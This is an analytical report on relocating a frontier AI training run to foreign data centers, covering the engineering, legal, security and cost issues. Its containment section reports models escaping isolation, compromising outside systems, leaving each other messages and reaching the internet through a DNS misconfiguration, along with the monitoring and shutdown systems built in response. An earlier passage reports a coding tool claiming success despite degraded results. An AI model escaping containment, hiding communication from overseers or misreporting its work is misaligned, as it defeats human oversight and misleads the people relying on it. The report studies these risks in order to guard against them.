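Preparation took much longer than the trip. The company's engineers spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data was abroad. Their cluster was very small by frontier standards.

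### Restarting on similar chips

Developers often restart large training runs. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s for 21.9 days, and the run recovered from 103 interruptions. The median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, and the cluster then took another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart sets a run back by roughly an hour in total.

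Restarting in a different building takes more work, even with similar chips. Each chip saves only its own share of the model, so if the new cluster has a different number of chips or connects them differently, the developer has to divide the model in a new way. *Universal Checkpointing* (2024) described this as a serious obstacle. With most training software at the time, a run that resumed in a new layout either crashed or ended up in an inconsistent state.

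Tools for converting checkpoints have largely solved that problem. Developers on the AI platform described in *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) converted checkpoints 1,870 times in six months when resuming pretraining. Reflection used five different layouts during Beam's reinforcement learning without losing progress.

A new layout can still slow a run down. *Flare* (2025) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that a team moved from one training framework on 1,888 Nvidia chips to another on 1,586. The new framework split one of the model's matrices four ways, which reduced its width on each chip from 33,936 to 8,484. Nvidia's chips multiply matrices fastest when the rows fill whole 128-byte blocks, and the new rows did not. A monitoring tool detected the slowdown, which the team had not reported, and engineers fixed it by padding the width to 8,512.

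The Nusajaya campus in Malaysia could cause a bigger problem of this kind, since Epoch AI thinks it has both H100s and B300s. Reflection kept the heaviest traffic in Beam's pretraining inside racks where 72 chips share a very fast connection. H100 servers usually connect only eight chips this way, so a run designed for the newer 72-chip racks would have to send much of that traffic over a slower network when using H100s.

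The developer also has to check that the new cluster gives the same results. Different chips and software libraries can round or add numbers in slightly different ways. These differences are normally harmless, but a bug can look much the same at first. When Reflection changes clusters, it trains a series of models of increasing size and checks that their loss, a measure of prediction error, has not materially changed. It also compares the loss step by step and tests whether the differences average to zero.

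Storage is a smaller obstacle. Lockwood analyzed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs and found that even trillion-parameter models need only a few hundred gigabytes per second of storage bandwidth. At 300 gigabytes per second, saving the reference run's checkpoint takes about a minute and a half. Reliability may be harder to achieve than speed, since Reflection's storage became slow or unreachable several times.

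Hardware failures will probably cause more trouble than moving the data, weights and software. Reflection found that how often its runs were interrupted depended more on the cluster than on its own software. Only 77 percent of Beam's pretraining time produced lasting progress, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. The share rose to 92 percent in the last few days, after engineers had fixed many of the problems. A developer that moved to an unfamiliar site would have to repeat some of that learning.

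Larger clusters fail more often. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the roughly 134,000 GB300s needed to finish the reference run in 100 days would have a failure about every 13 minutes, which is too often to restart the whole run each time. Frontier developers must therefore already have ways to keep the other chips training when some fail, and they would have to get these working with the new site's network and spare machines.

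No developer is publicly known to have moved a frontier-scale run to another country partway through, so any estimate of the total time is rough. Reflection tests each new or repaired machine for two to two and a half hours, and it tests the final software at reduced scale before using a whole cluster. A team that already knew the foreign site might need only a few days, but one or two weeks seems more realistic at an unfamiliar site with the same chips.

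Much of this work need not interrupt training. The old cluster can keep training while engineers test the new one, and the developer can copy the final checkpoint at the end. An emergency order to halt the run would prevent this overlap.

### Switching to another company's chips

Moving from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium costs far more than moving to another data center with the same chips, because much of the training software is specific to the chip. The heaviest calculations run in kernels, small programs that engineers write and tune for one type of hardware. Each company also has its own compiler, its own software for exchanging data between chips and its own way of connecting them. The developer has to replace the kernels, find a new way to divide the work among the chips, and tune the whole system until the chips spend little time waiting.

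Even a change between generations of Nvidia chips can affect a model's design. While moving to the newer Blackwell chips, Reflection found an error in a kernel for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. It cut the size of the model's attention heads from 256 to 128, which more kernels supported. A developer can't easily make such a change mid-run, because the weights it has already trained fit the old design, so it would have to repair or rewrite the kernel.

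Chinese developers have published some of the best accounts of training on different types of chips. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that the team training the Ling models checked the basic operations before moving to new hardware, but the loss still diverged between platforms. The engineers had to match the operations precisely, both when the model made predictions and when it calculated gradients. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), on another Chinese model, describes a similar problem that the team encountered before a launch on thousands of chips and fixed before full-scale training.

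The Ling team later got much better results. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) compares a model's training on Nvidia's Hopper chips and on other chips, and reports an average difference in loss within one-thousandth. A developer can therefore get nearly the same loss on two types of chip, but it needs time to find the differences between them.

AI programming tools are making it much cheaper to get code running on a different type of chip. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code move ten small research projects from Nvidia chips to TPUs. Eight met the researchers' standard for preserving the original results. The median project took less than two hours of the tool's time and about $10 in usage fees, though people had to step in 2.4 times on average.

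Checking the results was harder. Of 70 attempts to run the projects, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. In a separate test on four TPU chips, a model's accuracy fell from 86.53 to 84.89 percent even though the program finished normally and the tool reported success. The same project matched the Nvidia result on a single TPU chip. The likely cause was a library that limited the size of each chip's gradient before averaging the gradients, whereas the original code limited the combined gradient.

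A frontier developer would have to look for such errors on a system with tens of thousands of chips, and some might appear only after weeks of training. Several months is a reasonable guess for porting and testing a frontier run, though better AI tools could shorten the work. A company that already trains on several types of chips would need less time.

A developer can move a run within weeks only if the foreign cluster has chips that the developer's software already supports. A developer placing its next run abroad has more time, since its engineers can port the software while they wait for the site.

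### Test environments and tools for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also needs environments where the model can attempt tasks. For programming, these are sandboxes, where the model can run commands and test its code without affecting other systems. Some tasks also use a second model as a judge. Reflection generated more than 100 million task attempts in about four weeks, using around 10,500 GB300s.

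Reflection's sandboxes were spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions, so sandboxes do not have to be next to the AI chips. A developer could leave its sandboxes at home and connect to them from the foreign site. As with a split run, though, a training-stage rule might still apply to the sandboxes left at home.

Moving the sandboxes is mostly a software job. The developer has to copy the files that make up each environment, set up local copies of the code packages that tasks use, and decide which websites the model may reach. It also needs new login credentials for many connected services. One of Reflection's runs crashed because credentials expired partway through.

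### Who has to be on site

Most of the staff can stay in their home country. While Beam was training, Reflection had two people on call at a time, in 24-hour shifts, to respond to alerts and record failures in a shared log, all of which can be done remotely.

Automation has also reduced the number of people a run needs. Meta's engineers had to restart a much smaller run by hand at least 35 times in two months, according to *OPT* (2022). In Beam's reinforcement learning, software handled 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically. Automatic recovery can also bring large gains on other companies' chips. In *HLAT* (2024), a team training on Amazon's Trainium reported that its system ran 78 percent of the time without it and 99 percent with it.

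The foreign site still needs technicians to replace failed parts and maintain the power and cooling. An operating data center already employs them, while a new one has to hire and train them. The developer would probably also send a few of its own engineers for the first few weeks.

Remote work makes it cheaper to relocate a training run, but Congress could apply a rule governing model training to engineers in California who run a cluster in Malaysia. Moving enough engineers abroad to avoid the rule would take far longer than copying a checkpoint.

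### Host-country law on training data

Copying training data to a foreign server can bring it under the host country's copyright law, which generally applies to copies made in that country. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped the training claim during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. A developer that moved its training to Britain would give copyright owners that evidence.

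EU law, which applies in Portugal, lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Most lawyers take this to include AI training. American courts apply the more flexible fair use test, which has no formal opt-out. A developer that had relied on fair use might therefore need to remove some material before copying its data to Sines. Finding that material in 330 TB of text could take much longer than the transfer.

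A company with European customers may have done some of this work already. The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, wherever they train those models.

Privacy law can also apply, since text from the web contains names, addresses and other personal data. If an American developer rents servers from a Portuguese company, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the Portuguese company, which must secure the data and follow EU rules when sending it back to the United States. Renting the servers does not by itself bring the developer under the GDPR. If the developer trains through its own European subsidiary, the full regulation is more likely to apply, including the need for a legal basis to use personal data.

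Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act can apply more directly because it covers foreign companies that use equipment in Malaysia to process personal data for commercial transactions, unless the data is only passing through the country.

A run that has reached reinforcement learning raises fewer of these problems, because the developer doesn't have to move the pretraining text abroad. The weights could still cause legal trouble in Europe, where a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized.

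## Security of a foreign site

Moving a run abroad exposes it to four risks. Someone could steal the weights, the host government could get into the site or seize it, an enemy could attack the building, or the model could get past the barriers meant to contain it. Their severity depends on the country. Physical attack is mainly a concern in the Gulf, for example, while theft is a problem everywhere, including the United States.

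### What it takes to protect the weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The reference model's weights take up 4 TB, which would fit on three hard drives like the ones the Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia.

The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The table shows some of the requirements for buildings and staff. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

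| Level | Attackers it should stop | Building | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud provider's data center | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, authorized entry only, a log of visitors | Regular mandatory training |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices | A program to detect insider threats |
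| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | More guards, a log of all access, no devices near the weights | Occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, rigorous device inspections | Supervision of everyone who enters |

Much of the protection at the higher levels comes from making the weights slow to copy. SL4 requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. If the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying the reference model's weights would take

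(4 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁷ = 3.2 million seconds

or 37 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The building must have shielding against radio signals, interlocking doors at every entrance and no windows unless safety codes require them. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

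Few of these features can be added quickly. A developer that moved a run within weeks would have to accept the protection the foreign site already had, while one that built a site over several years could design it for SL5 from the start.

SL5 would also make it hard to split a run across sites. The draft requires each isolated system that can read the weights to stay inside one facility, and data too large for the system's outgoing link to be moved on encrypted drives. Even the least demanding DiLoCo setup described earlier needs 0.7 Gbps, 70 times the link limit in the example above. Thiergart and colleagues warn that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules. A developer could still relocate a run by flying a checkpoint abroad.

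### When a foreign company runs the building

A developer that rents a foreign site relies on the owner's guards, technicians and entry records, which is normal at lower security levels. At security level 5 (SL5), the developer would need its own cleared staff on site to escort the owner's technicians. Hardware fails so often in a large cluster that the escorts would be busy even if only a small share of failures needed repair by hand.

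Vetting those technicians is also a problem. Private companies can only check records they can lawfully obtain, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the most capable states. In another country, an American developer would probably need the host government's help to vet technicians properly, and it couldn't rely on that help if the host government were the suspected thief.

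A site's ownership also affects its security. RAND's SL4 includes vetting investors and other people with influence over the developer, and it would make sense to vet a landlord the same way. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the Abu Dhabi campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, the developer would first have to find out who owns the chips and whether any of its neighbors are Chinese companies.

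Encryption can reduce the need to trust the data center's owner. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so whoever runs the server can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the idea but considered it unready for large-scale use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the server's main processor. Chip makers also do not design their protections to withstand physical attacks, and the data center's owner has plenty of physical access to the servers.

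### What the host government can do

A government, including a democratic one, can order a data center's owner to hand over data, admit inspectors or keep an order secret. In early 2025 Britain reportedly issued a secret order for access to Apple customers' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users. An order to the data center's owner is less useful if only the developer holds the encryption keys, but the government could then serve the order on the developer's local subsidiary or staff.

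A host government can also take control of a company. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, though it suspended the order within two months. A government that did the same to an AI data center would gain the chips, and perhaps the model weights if they were on site and poorly encrypted.

Covert access is harder to rule out. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting agents hired, all of which are easier for an intelligence service on its own territory. RAND warns that securing weights will be significantly harder for AI companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. The same presumably applies to a foreign company's data center in such a country.

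Electricity gives the host another form of control. The UAE's utilities are state-owned, so the government could stop a run by cutting off its power, even without access to the weights. A developer with a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere would lose time but not the model.

Contracts offer some protection. A developer can insist on its own locks and network equipment, the right to inspect the site, notice of government orders, and compensation if it loses access. It can also have disputes heard by arbitrators in a neutral country. But a contract can't override the host country's law, and a secret order may prevent the data center's owner from giving notice.

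Investment treaties let a foreign investor claim compensation from a government that seizes its property. As of 2025 the United States had no such treaty with the UAE, Malaysia or Norway, although a developer might be covered if it invested through a subsidiary in a country that had one with the host government. Cases often take years, and compensation could pay for new chips but could not undo the copying of the model's weights.

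A "data embassy" offers stronger legal protection. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, Estonian government data in a Luxembourg data center has protections similar to an embassy's. Saudi Arabia proposed a law in 2025 that would let some data centers operate under another country's law. The drawback for a developer trying to avoid an American rule is that the rule would be easier to enforce at a site governed by American law.

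The UAE also has practical reasons not to take the weights. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for advanced US technology. Openly seizing a site would put its future chip supply at risk, and American export licences can carry security conditions. These incentives do less to deter secret copying because, according to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

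### The strikes on Gulf data centers

The war with Iran began in February 2026. After US and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

Some of the damage was permanent. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE availability zones (groups of data centers designed to fail independently). AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers in both countries lost data for good. AWS also could not bring some of the sites back into service (Arab News, 2026, *Amazon says unable to reactivate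 UAE, Bahrain data centers*).

Bahrain may have been hit again after the March strike. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran had reason to exaggerate the claim.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a purported map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

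On September 11, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Four of the six people who described the changes said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer site. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains. The redesign included drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

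G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review". This is compatible with the account of Reuters' sources, who expected the 1 GW first phase to go ahead with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and timing.

Spreading the later phases across several sites would protect the project as a whole but make training harder. A developer would need fiber between the sites to use them for one run, and would have more buildings and cables to defend. The first phase matters more for the next few years. At its projected size of 2 million H100-equivalents, it could finish the reference run in about 17 days, so a single site would still be useful for training and an attractive target.

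A developer can protect a training run's progress from a missile strike by copying checkpoints to another country. A strike would still destroy the cluster, but it would set the run back only to the last copy. The reference run's 28 TB checkpoint takes less than an hour to send at 100 Gbps. However, a site that limits outbound bandwidth to 10 Mbps to guard against theft would need about 260 days to send the same checkpoint. It would have to send its backups out on encrypted drives instead, probably less often.

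The developer would still have to find another cluster, and large ones are scarce abroad. Rebuilding could also be slow because of the long wait for electrical transformers.

### What the war risk costs

Ordinary commercial insurance often excludes war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Insurers also reduced the amount of cover they would sell.

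Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled how the war might affect the lifetime value of a 100 MW data center in the UAE and compared it with a similar US site worth about $10 billion.

| Scenario | Delay | Increase in non-IT construction costs | Annual war insurance | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% lower |
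| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital cost | 7.8% lower |

The UAE site is worth about $170 million less than the American one in the short war and about $780 million less in the long war. Much of the loss comes from delay. In the same model, a one-year delay lowers a US site's value by about 5.5 percent, roughly half of the 11.3-point fall between the UAE's no-war and long-war results.

The insurance assumptions may be too low. The quoted wartime price was 5 percent of the amount insured, five to ten times the annual rates in the scenarios. Fully insuring Stargate UAE's $30 billion first phase at that price would cost $1.5 billion, and insurers might not sell that much cover. Prices may well have fallen since, and an owner could choose to insure only part of the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their war estimates highly uncertain.

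These results are most useful to an investor whose site survives, because neither scenario includes a direct hit. Insurance also would not cover a developer's lost lead over its competitors. For a company planning to put its most important run in Abu Dhabi, the possibility of losing that lead to a direct hit could matter more than a few percent of the building's value.

### Containing the model during training

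A model being trained with reinforcement learning can run code and use tools, so it can also interfere with the systems around it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models had reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used that service to leave messages for one another, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

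A smaller failure followed on September 20, when a model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

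In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out stronger safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier training now runs offline, behind three barriers. Sandboxes limit what each model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and an outer boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers, and monitoring automatically stops a job if a model gets online.

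OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers evaluations, data processing, and training jobs in which a model generates answers. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

A foreign site would have to reproduce all of this, starting with the outer boundary, which in a rented building has to include the landlord's network equipment and any remote connections suppliers use to maintain power and cooling. The developer would also need local copies of the software its models use. If it left its sandboxes at home, as it could for a reinforcement learning run, the link to them would be another possible way out of the boundary.

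Distance would barely delay an order to stop the model, but a broken connection could block it. If the foreign site lost contact with a control system in the United States, the safest design would stop the model until the connection returned. The developer could avoid these stoppages by putting a second control system on site, but would then need people there with the authority to use it.

Monitoring also takes computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that it needs about 20 percent as much as the activity it monitors. If generating answers accounts for four-fifths of a reinforcement learning run, as in INTELLECT-2, monitoring adds

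0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent

to the computation. On a foreign cluster with no capacity to spare, that part of the run would take 16 percent longer.

The software for these safeguards could be copied quickly, but testing them in an unfamiliar network would take time. OpenAI's two failures involved a package service and a DNS setting on systems that its own engineers ran. A hurried move could introduce many similar mistakes, and a developer escaping an emergency halt would be under pressure to start before finding them. Pretraining is less of a concern because the model isn't taking actions while it learns to predict text.

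### How American and allied sites compare

American sites have serious weaknesses too. RAND cites successful break-ins at US intelligence agencies, nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to secure American AI systems because they already face sophisticated state hackers. Both of OpenAI's containment failures also happened on its own research systems, with no foreign landlord involved.

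Some leaks have little to do with where the data center is. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Training methods are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. If most researchers stayed in California, moving the chips to Portugal would barely change that risk.

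A foreign site should be compared with an actual American one, which is probably well short of SL5. A new building abroad with good guards and the developer's own staff could be safer than an older rented site in the United States. The developer would still have to deal with a second government, and with more suppliers and employees it did not know.

Norway is much safer than the Gulf in several respects. It is a NATO member with independent courts, and its data centers have not come under missile attack. Its intelligence service can collect communications that cross the border, but under a 2020 law it needs court approval to search them. A developer would have more reason to expect a fair hearing for a legal challenge there than in the UAE, where the national security adviser controls the company leading the project.

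The main physical threat in Norway is Russian sabotage. Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers for opening a valve at a dam in Bremanger in April 2025, releasing water for about four hours. No one was hurt, but the case is relevant to a data center that depends on hydropower. Narvik, the planned location of Stargate Norway, is less than 500 km from Russia and has an ice-free port that NATO could use to bring in troops. In a war with Russia, a data center there could be in danger because, like one next to Al Dhafra, it would be near a military target.

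## What a run costs abroad compared with home

Computing time costs about the same in most countries, because most of the cost is chips, which sell at similar prices everywhere. A developer that plans ahead could train abroad for a few percent more or less than the American price, though it might also lose money on capacity it left behind. A developer that moves a run in a hurry could easily pay an extra billion dollars or more.

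### What a site costs to build

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large American AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Chips and other IT equipment account for $30 billion, or 68 percent. The other $14 billion pays for land, buildings, labor, and cooling and electrical systems. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that the IT share is about 80 percent.

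Construction is the part of capital cost that varies by country. KPMG's *Global data centre cost benchmarks* also attributes regional differences mainly to construction rather than equipment prices. The table shows construction costs from the 2025 and 2026 editions of an index by the consulting firm Turner & Townsend. The 2026 figures come from Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*. Most of the 2025 figures come from Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends*. The 2025 figures for London and Frankfurt come from Nasni Consultants' *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits*, and those for Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai come from Ngo (2025), *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction*.

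| Location | 2025, dollars per watt | 2026, dollars per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Zurich | 14.2 | 15.9 |
| Singapore | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| Silicon Valley | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Oslo | 12.4 | no figure |
| London | 12.0 | no figure |
| Frankfurt | 11.6 | no figure |
| Kuala Lumpur | 11.4 | no figure |
| Phoenix | 9.8 | no figure |
| United Arab Emirates | no figure | 9.2 |
| Mumbai | no figure | 6.8 |
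| Shanghai | 6.1 | 5.8 |

Phoenix is a more typical benchmark than Silicon Valley, since companies build their largest sites in cheaper places. In 2025 a site in Oslo cost $2.6 billion more per gigawatt than one in Phoenix, or about 6 percent of the $44 billion total. A site in Kuala Lumpur cost $1.6 billion more per gigawatt than one in Phoenix.

American construction costs then rose 13 percent in 2026, more than twice the global rate, according to International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). If costs in Phoenix rose at the national average, they reached about $11.10 per watt. Building in the UAE would then save $1.9 billion per gigawatt, or 4 percent of the total, and building in Mumbai about 10 percent. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s data-centre allure costs at least a third lower*, also finds construction cheaper in India, at $6–7 million per megawatt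 compared with $10–14 million in the United States.

The index is an imperfect guide to frontier sites because it assumes a standard 60 MW facility, and the 2025 edition covers ordinary air-cooled cloud data centers. Turner & Townsend found that liquid-cooled sites for AI cost 7 to 10 percent more in the United States, but had too little data to estimate their cost elsewhere.

### Carnegie's model of a site's value

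Cheap construction is worth little if the site opens late. The Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues compares construction costs and delays in a financial model of a new 100 MW data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The model adds up the site's cash flows over twelve years and discounts them by 6 percent a year after inflation, a rate that reflects how cheaply large technology companies can raise money. It then adds a terminal value for whatever the site is worth after that:

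value = sum of [cash flow in year *t* ÷ 1.06ᵗ] + 8 × average annual EBITDA ÷ 1.06¹²

EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Since 8 ÷ 1.06¹² is about 4, the terminal value is worth about as much today as four years of average earnings.

The owner initially rents out Nvidia GB200 chips for $10 an hour each. The lowest advertised price in May 2026 was $10.50. Customers use the chips 70 percent of the time, and the rental price falls as newer chips appear. The owner replaces all the chips every four years. Each country has its own construction costs, electricity prices, taxes and opening date.

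An American site has an estimated value of about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose if one assumption changed.

| Change to the American site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
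| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

The cost of a year's delay is close to what discounting alone would produce. At a 6 percent discount rate, receiving $10 billion one year later reduces its present value by $566 million. The model therefore measures what delay costs a landlord. It includes no separate cost for an AI developer falling behind its competitors, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues name as one of the reasons delay is so damaging.

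The UAE's 3.5 percent prewar advantage over the United States is worth about $350 million in this model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the two countries' high rankings largely to speed. But the UAE is only two months faster than the United States, which is worth about $120 million if three months are worth $178 million. Most of the UAE's advantage must come from something else, such as cheaper construction or lower taxes.

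That advantage is also small compared with the uncertainty in the model. If revenue were 5 percent higher, the site would be worth 8.5 percent more. The model assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every country and that each new generation of chips is as profitable as the last. The terminal value looks too high, because EBITDA leaves out the cost of replacing the chips. Because the model discounts year by year, a delay that pushes a large chip purchase into the next year can make the site look more valuable. This is why a six-month delay costs well over half as much as a full-year one.

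The ranking of countries is more reliable than the dollar figures because errors that affect every country equally matter less in a comparison. However, a 3.5 percent lead is too small to determine which of the top two is better.

### From a site's lifetime to one run

A developer that rents a cluster for 100 days doesn't pay directly for most of the items in the Carnegie model. The site's owner pays the construction costs and property taxes and benefits from an early opening, and these affect the developer only through the rent. Electricity is easier to assign to a single run because the bill depends on how long the chips run.

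Take a site that draws 1 GW for 100 days. It uses

1,000,000 kW × 2,400 hours = 2.4 billion kWh

which costs $180 million at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity abroad costs twice as much, the run costs another $180 million.

The computing time is worth far more than the electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month once it reaches full capacity. At that rate, using 1 GW for 100 days would cost about $6.6 billion, so doubling the electricity price would add less than 3 percent. The $6.6 billion assumes that customers use the chips 70 percent of the time. A training run uses them almost constantly, which would raise the cost to $9.4 billion at the same hourly price, though a customer that large would expect a discount.

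Electricity is a bigger share of the cost for a company that owns its site. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt if the gigawatt includes power for cooling and other overheads. Spreading the IT share over four years and the rest over twelve gives roughly $1.6 billion for 100 days, before staff and financing. Electricity would then be about 10 percent of the total. Even so, an owner could easily accept a higher electricity price to start sooner, because the chips lose about $14 million of value a day whether or not they have power.

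The reference run needs a smaller cluster, about 134,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for 100 days. At $10 per chip-hour it costs

134,000 × 2,400 × $10 ≈ $3.2 billion

or $32 million a day. Its electricity costs about $65 million, assuming the site draws 360 MW including cooling.

### Rent, taxes and subsidies

Rental prices differ less between countries than construction costs do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charged in January 2026 for chips of the H100's generation. Prices in most of the countries in their model were within a 10 percent band, while South Korea's were 23 percent higher. On the reference run, a 10 percent difference is $320 million, about five times what doubling the electricity price would add.

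These are advertised prices for small customers who mostly run finished models. A developer that wants 134,000 chips in one place has to negotiate a price, which will depend on how badly the owner wants to keep its existing tenants. Cheap land in Malaysia won't lower the rent much while customers are competing for every available chip.

Tax matters more to the site's owner than to a visiting developer. In the Carnegie model, losing state incentives, typically exemptions from sales tax on equipment, would reduce an American site's value by $338 million. A foreign site doesn't get those incentives, but it would avoid an American tariff on imported servers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues define a moderate tariff as 20 percent on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60 percent of the increase. Such a tariff would offset about half the benefit of the state incentives.

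Corporate income tax is a weak reason to move a run. The UAE has taxed large multinationals at a rate of at least 15 percent since January 2025, compared with the US federal rate of 21 percent. But a training run is an expense, and the profits come later from selling the model. A developer that is still losing money would save little or nothing.

India offers the most striking tax break. Its 2026 budget gives foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 on cloud services they sell worldwide from Indian data centers. A developer training its own model in Mumbai isn't selling cloud services, so it would benefit only if a foreign cloud company passed on part of the saving. Opening data centers sooner would help India more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank it fifth of the ten countries and calculate that it would rise to second if its projects opened a year earlier.

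### Capacity left behind

A developer that moves a run abroad may still have to pay for chips at home. Large computing contracts often require customers to pay for reserved capacity even if they don't use it, though the exact terms are rarely public. If the home cluster sat idle for the whole reference run, the developer would in effect pay for the run twice.

That is unlikely in the present market. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article on the property firm's research, reports that only 1.4 percent of data center capacity in the main markets was vacant in the first half of 2026. AI developers are also short of chips for their own customers. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it needed the capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

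A developer could use the home cluster to serve customers, or sublet it if the contract allowed. Subletting at a 20 percent discount would cost $640 million over 100 days. The discount could be larger if a new rule halted training at several developers at the same time, since they would all have spare chips to rent out.

### What each move would cost

The table gives rough ranges for how much more the reference run would cost abroad than at home. The assumptions about rent have the largest effect. For a move within weeks, the developer pays 25 to 100 percent above the normal price, because it has to persuade an owner to displace other tenants. The lower figure is plausible because chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in 2026 without any rush to leave the United States. For the next run, the developer has already reserved space abroad and pays within 10 percent of the American price.

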